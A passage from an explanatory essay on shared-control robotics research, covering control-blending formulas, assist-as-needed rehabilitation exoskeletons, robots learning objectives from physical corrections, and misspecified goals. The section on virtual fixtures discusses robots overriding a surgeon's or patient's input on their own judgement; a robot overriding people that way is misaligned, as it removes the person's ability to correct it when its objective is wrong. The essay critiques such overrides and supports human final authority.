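where p is confidence in the person's intent, q is confidence in the robot's ability, and d is the disagreement between the two commands, from 0 for the same direction to 1 for opposite directions. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the robot is 90% sure of the intent but has an ability score of only 0.2, and the disagreement is 0.5, its share is 17%. Without q in the formula it would be 88%.

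Twelve people used a small robot arm to put objects in a bin and to stack them. Half the trials used cubes like those in the training data and half used unfamiliar Lego pieces. The full rule succeeded in 92% of trials, compared with 83% for manual control, 44% for the version without q, and 10% for a fixed half-and-half average. With the Lego pieces, the full rule succeeded in 83% of trials and the version without q in 25%.

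The comparison between the two confidence rules is convincing, because Du and colleagues varied the order in which people tried the assisted methods. The advantage over manual control is much less certain, because it amounts to four trials out of 48 and everyone used manual control first, so they had more practice when they tried the assisted methods. Participants also rated manual control slightly higher, at 3.96 against 3.66 out of 5, though the difference was not statistically significant. Much of the benefit may come from the robot learning to intervene less. The measure of ability can also be misleading, since four movements can agree closely and all be wrong.

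### The authors' own controller

The survey's rehabilitation case study is the minimal assist-as-needed controller, which Pehlivan, Losey and O'Malley published in 2016. It runs on the RiceWrist-S, an exoskeleton that turns the forearm and bends the wrist in two directions. The patient holds a handle and follows a moving target on a screen, and the controller sets how much the exoskeleton helps.

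To help as little as possible, the controller must estimate how much the patient is contributing. A force sensor in the handle would measure this, but Pehlivan's group left it out to save money. They used a model of the exoskeleton to predict how the joints should move under the motors' known torques, and sensors to measure the joints' actual motion. The controller attributes the difference to the patient. For example, if the model predicts an acceleration of 20 rad/s², the joint actually accelerates at 30 rad/s², and its inertia is 0.01 kg·m², the patient must be adding 0.1 N·m. The controller makes this comparison continuously using a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a model's predictions with noisy measurements. It would also attribute the effect of anything missing from the model, such as unexpected friction, to the patient.

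An earlier controller by Wolbrecht and colleagues learned the patient's force as a function of position, on the assumption that a patient who is weak at one point in the movement will be weak there again. Patients with neurological injuries are often less consistent than this. Pehlivan's group compared the earlier estimator with their own and, after 60 seconds, began applying forces that did not depend on position. The earlier estimator's error grew as these forces increased, while the newer one's stayed roughly constant.

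The controller subtracts the patient's estimated contribution from the torque it would otherwise supply. If a movement needs 1 N·m and the patient provides 0.7, the robot adds about 0.3. A spring-like pull towards the target path corrects any remaining error, and its stiffness determines how far the patient can stray. In a simplified case with 0.2 N·m left over, a stiffness of 2 N·m/rad holds the wrist within about 6° of the path, and half that stiffness allows about 11°. Pehlivan's group proved that the error stays within a limit of this kind, which a therapist can adjust.

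After each trial, the controller adds up the patient's error, then raises the stiffness for the next trial if the error was large or lowers it if the error was small. Some error always remains if the patient lets the robot do all the work.

The target moves along its path at a set speed, and getting ahead of it counts as an error, so the spring would pull back patients who are doing well. A second rule, which the survey calls the decay algorithm, lets able users go faster than the target. In tests with this rule, users reached the goal sooner than they would have by following the reference path.

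These tests show that the controller estimates force well and doesn't hold back a capable user, but not that it helps patients recover. The controller still treats the reference path as the right one, so a patient who reaches the goal smoothly by a different route will build up error and find the robot stiffer on the next attempt.

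## Whether the robot serves the person's goals

A rehabilitation robot that stiffens because a patient took a different route is following its design, but it may be working against what the patient wants. Researchers call the problem of getting an AI system to pursue people's actual goals "alignment". Losey and colleagues don't discuss AI alignment by name, but their framework can keep a robot in line with a person's goals if four conditions hold: the intent the robot detects reflects the person's goal, the robot can learn the objective behind an action, it settles conflicts with the person in the right way, and the person can tell what it is doing.

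### When the goal is to manage without the robot

A rehabilitation robot can correctly detect and assist every movement a patient intends and still fail the patient, whose goal is to move without it. The survey's evidence on training shows how this can happen. Devices that guide trainees by force improve performance while they are attached, but in several studies the skill neither lasted nor carried over to a similar task. Winstein and colleagues found the same with frequent physical guidance in a reaching task. According to the guidance hypothesis, extra feedback can harm learning if people rely on it for more than reducing their errors. Losey and colleagues suspect that trainees in these studies also relied on the guidance to work out how to do the task.

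Some of the survey's evidence is more encouraging. In one study of complex movements, force guidance combined with visual feedback improved learning as well as performance. Trainees may also depend less on guidance that comes after each attempt rather than during it.

Assist-as-needed control is meant to prevent dependence by helping as little as possible. Frullo, Elinger and colleagues, including O'Malley, tested it in *Effects of Assist-As-Needed Upper Extremity Robotic Therapy after Incomplete Spinal Cord Injury* (2017) on people whose injuries had left some nerve pathways intact. Seventeen people enrolled and 14 completed the therapy, on average 16 years after their injury. Each had ten 90-minute sessions in an exoskeleton that moves the elbow and wrist. One group used an assist-as-needed controller related to the one in the survey. Patients in the other group started each movement by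 pushing hard enough in the right direction, and the robot then carried the arm to the target.

The assist-as-needed controller included a check on intent. A stretched muscle can spring back towards the middle of its range without any effort, and the robot could misclassify this as a fast, deliberate movement. The controller therefore let patients speed up the exercise only if they had got ahead of the planned movement both on the way out and on the way back.

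The main measure was the Action Research Arm Test, in which a therapist scores each of 19 gripping, pinching and reaching tasks from 0 to 3. The therapist did not know which treatment each patient had received. Scores did not change significantly over time (p = 0.128), and the change did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.334). Two months after treatment, the assist-as-needed group had gained an average of 4.33 points and the other group about one point. The smallest gain that matters to stroke patients is 5.7 points, and nobody has established the figure for spinal cord injury.

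The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. Frullo and colleagues calculated that they needed 20 people to finish, but their analysis of the clinical scores included only 13. The robot's measurements looked considerably better than the clinical scores. Before each session, patients moved the exoskeleton with its motors off, and their movements became smoother over the therapy. The assist-as-needed group improved on every joint, although a direct comparison clearly favoured it in only one of four directions of movement. The controller also reduced its corrective force at the wrist as the sessions went on. Patients got better at the exercise in the device they had practised with, but the trial did not show that they could use their arms better outside it.

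Later evidence is only slightly more positive. *The Impact of Robotic Therapy on the Self-Perception of Upper Limb Function* reports on 26 people with neck-level injuries who had 40 sessions of either robotic therapy or extra conventional therapy. Both groups improved, and the robot group gained more in feeding themselves (2.00 points against 1.18, p = 0.03), but this is a single item on a broader scale. The protocol for a newer trial, *Effectiveness of Robot-Assisted Versus Conventional Occupational Therapy on Changes in Upper Extremity*, still describes robotic therapy for these injuries as safe and feasible but not proven effective. For stroke, the survey cites a six-month trial of 127 people in which robotic and traditional therapy produced similar improvements.

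### Learning the objective behind a push

Many robots yield when someone pushes them and go back to their old path when the person lets go. If a robot is carrying a mug too high above a table, the person has to keep pushing it down. The survey briefly mentions an alternative: the robot treats the push as evidence about the person's reward function, the score the person would give to each possible behaviour. Bajcsy, Losey, O'Malley and Dragan developed this idea in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017).

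Their robot assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as how close the mug is to the table and how upright it is. It knows the features but not the weights. When someone pushes the arm, the robot bends its planned path smoothly in the direction of the push, keeping both ends fixed, and takes the bent path as the one the person wanted. It adds up each feature along both paths and changes the weights:

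new weight = old weight + α × (total on the bent path − total on the planned path)

The learning rate, α, sets how much the robot learns from one push. With α = 0.1, a push that raises the total for closeness to the table from 4 to 7 raises the weight on closeness by 0.3. The robot then plans the rest of the task with the new weights, so the mug stays low after the person lets go. Learning a weight is more useful than memorising a path because the robot will also carry the mug lower over a second table.

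Bajcsy and colleagues ran a user study in which participants corrected a robot arm that was holding a cup at the wrong angle, moving too high above a table, or passing too close to a laptop. They compared a robot that learned from these corrections with one that yielded to pushes but never updated its weights. In all three tasks, participants used less total effort and spent less time pushing when the robot learned. But the researchers had chosen the correct behaviour and demonstrated it beforehand, so the study shows that people can teach a robot a known objective with less work. It does not test whether the robot can work out what people want when they have not decided themselves.

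A push can also teach the robot something by accident. In the example above, the person might tilt the mug slightly while pushing it down, reducing the total for uprightness from 9 to 8. The robot would then lower the weight on keeping the mug upright by 0.1. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues prevent this by assuming that each push is meant to change only one feature. The robot updates only the weight of the feature that changed most, here closeness to the table. However, when someone wants to change two features at once, the robot ignores one of the changes.

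*Physical Interaction as Communication* also links its problem directly to alignment research, describing the most general version as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In this game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, a robot has to serve an objective that only the person knows. Solving even a simplified version exactly would take far too long for a moving robot, so the robot uses several shortcuts. One is the shortcut from hindsight optimization, which means the robot never acts just to find out what the person wants.

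*Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018) removes this limitation by having the robot track how sure it is of each weight. In its example, a person pushes a robot carrying coffee away from a laptop near a table. The push moves the arm away from both, so the original method would teach the robot to avoid both, even if the person doesn't mind it crossing the table. With the newer method, the robot is confident about the laptop but unsure about the table. It can start its next practice run from a position that makes the person's correction more informative, or stay away from the table if no more corrections are coming.

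The method replaces the fixed learning rate with the gain of a Kalman filter. In a simplified case with one weight, the gain is P/(P + N), where P is the robot's uncertainty about the weight and N is the noise in people's corrections. If N is 1, the gain is 0.8 when P is 4 and 0.2 when P is 0.25, so the same push changes an uncertain weight four times as much as a fairly certain one. Losey and O'Malley found that tracking uncertainty led to faster learning, but they tested the method on simulated users.

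### When the robot cannot represent the goal

These methods all assume that the designers have listed every feature the person cares about. If uprightness is missing from the list, someone who tries to straighten a tilted mug and nudges the arm down in the process will teach the robot to move closer to the table. The mug will still be tilted, so the person will probably push again, and the robot will move even lower.

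Keeping track of uncertainty does not solve this. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) points out that such a robot considers which of its hypotheses is right, but not whether they might all be wrong. In a Kalman filter, for example, the uncertainty left after a correction does not depend on what the correction was, which is why the robot can calculate it in advance. A push that the robot's hypotheses explain badly therefore makes it as confident as an informative push would. The 2020 paper proposes that the robot estimate how well its hypotheses explain the person's input, and learn less when they explain it badly.

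Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, apply the same remedy to the robot's share of control. In policy blending, a robot can become almost certain of the wrong goal because it only compares the goals it knows. If the person's path is a detour with an extra cost of 10 for one known goal and 15 for the other, the first gets a probability of over 99%, although neither explains the path well. Zurek and colleagues instead calculate a confidence for each goal:

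confidence = (time steps × directions of movement) / (2 × extra cost)

This leaves out a small adjustment they add to the extra cost. The person's share of control is 1 divided by the confidence, capped at 1. After six time steps of movement in three directions, an extra cost of 10 gives a confidence of 0.9, and the person keeps full control. An extra cost of 1 gives a confidence of 9, and the robot takes 89% of the control.

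They tested this on a simulated arm that people steered with a keyboard. They calculated how much control different rules would give the robot along an efficient path to a goal it did not know. A rule based on relative probability would quickly have given the robot full control to help with the wrong goal, whereas the new rule would have left the person in charge. In a user study, the new method outperformed earlier ones on unknown tasks and did about as well on known ones. The robot can also ask for a few demonstrations of the new task and help with it next time.

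Confidence can also be low because the person has a tremor or little practice. The formula measures how inefficient the person's path is for each known goal, and these users will take inefficient paths even to known goals. The robot would then withdraw its help from the people who need it most. An assistive version would need to learn how each user normally moves before treating an odd path as a sign of a new goal.

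### Correcting or deferring

Losey and colleagues ask whether a robot that detects an unexpected intent should try to correct it or defer to the person. They write that, for safety, the person must always keep final authority in a conflict. But they also describe virtual fixtures that weaken or cancel a person's input when acting on it would lead to a bad outcome. With such a fixture, a surgeon whose instrument reaches the edge of a forbidden region does not have final authority over that movement.

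The argument for cancelling the input is that people make mistakes. If, in every 1,000 movements, a surgeon's hand slipped across the boundary ten times and the surgeon crossed it deliberately once, to stop unexpected bleeding, a fixture that blocked every crossing would be right ten times out of eleven. In principle, a robot that knew the surgeon's objective and how often the surgeon slips would never do worse on average than one that always obeyed, because it could still obey whenever that was best.

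Robots rarely know either of these things. If blocking the deliberate crossing does 20 times as much harm as allowing one slip, the fixture causes twice as much harm as obeying the person would. The boundary may also be in the wrong place. Overriding the person is especially risky when the robot has the wrong objective, because the person's resistance may be the only evidence of the mistake. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, argue that the person should lead because autonomous systems often lack common sense and a nuanced understanding of human values. They add that frequent overrides without a clear reason can frustrate users and erode their trust.

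The survey's two positions are compatible if final authority means control over the fixture rather than over every movement. A surgeon could approve the boundary before the operation and switch it off during it. Li and Okamura's fixture, which relaxes when the operator seems to be trying to leave it, is faster than a switch but depends on the robot inferring the operator's intent correctly. Blocking a movement by default seems reasonable when it would cause irreversible harm and the surgeon has checked the boundary, provided there is an override that does not depend on the robot's judgement.

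Rehabilitation is a harder case because two of the patient's own goals may conflict. A patient may want to stop pushing now but also want to recover the use of the arm. A robot that always defers to the first wish does little for the second, so some trainers deliberately make the exercise more difficult. The patient can agree to this in advance, but should still be able to stop.

### What the person can tell about the robot

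People can use their authority well only if they know what the robot is doing. Losey and colleagues say that feedback helps users infer how control is divided and what their role is. They cite no experiment for this, and they mostly discuss feedback that gives the person information about the environment or tells them how to move. They mention only in passing that a robot might need to communicate its intentions.

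Patients using their wrist exoskeleton could in principle work out from ordinary feedback that the robot had taken more control. The patient feels a corrective torque through the handle and sees the error on a screen. Torque alone would not be enough, because a small error with a stiff robot can produce the same torque as a larger error with a softer one. A patient who also sees the error could notice that the same error now produces a stronger push. However, patients may not notice this in the middle of an exercise.

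Force also reveals little about what a robot has learned. Someone who has pushed the coffee away from the laptop will see the robot avoid the laptop, but has no reason to suspect that it now avoids the table too. In Losey and O'Malley's method, the robot shows its planned path before each correction, so the person can spot such a mistake, but only if the path passes somewhere the mistake would show. A robot that chooses situations where it is least sure of the person's preferences may therefore learn more and also help the person understand it.

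Hagenow and colleagues suggest that robots should display their plans and notify the person before taking or returning control. They also suggest that generative models could produce short videos of ways the robot might proceed, from which the person could choose. But more communication is not always better. Matsumoto and Riek (2022), in *Shared Control in Human Robot Teaming*, list mental burden, interruptions, and conflicts between what people prefer and what performs best among the main challenges in designing communication. A surgeon may need to know immediately that a fixture has blocked a movement, but probably does not want a message every time the robot's share of control changes by a few percent.

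### How people may change to suit the robot

Most of the experiments that Hagenow and colleagues surveyed lasted less than an hour. Over months or years, some problems may disappear as people get used to their robots, but others may emerge. Hagenow and colleagues worry that people will change their habits to suit what the robot does well. For example, someone whose robot makes good coffee but bad tea may settle for coffee more often.

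This could happen even if the robot detected every request correctly and always deferred to the person. It isn't necessarily bad, since people reasonably consider effort when they choose what to do, and a person with limited movement may gladly give up tea for a drink they can make without a carer. But a robot that learns from past choices could strengthen the habit. If someone has chosen coffee eight times out of ten, mainly because the tea is so bad, the robot might start the next morning by putting the probability that they want coffee at 80%. It would then start helping sooner when they reached for the coffee than for the tea, which would make tea even more trouble.
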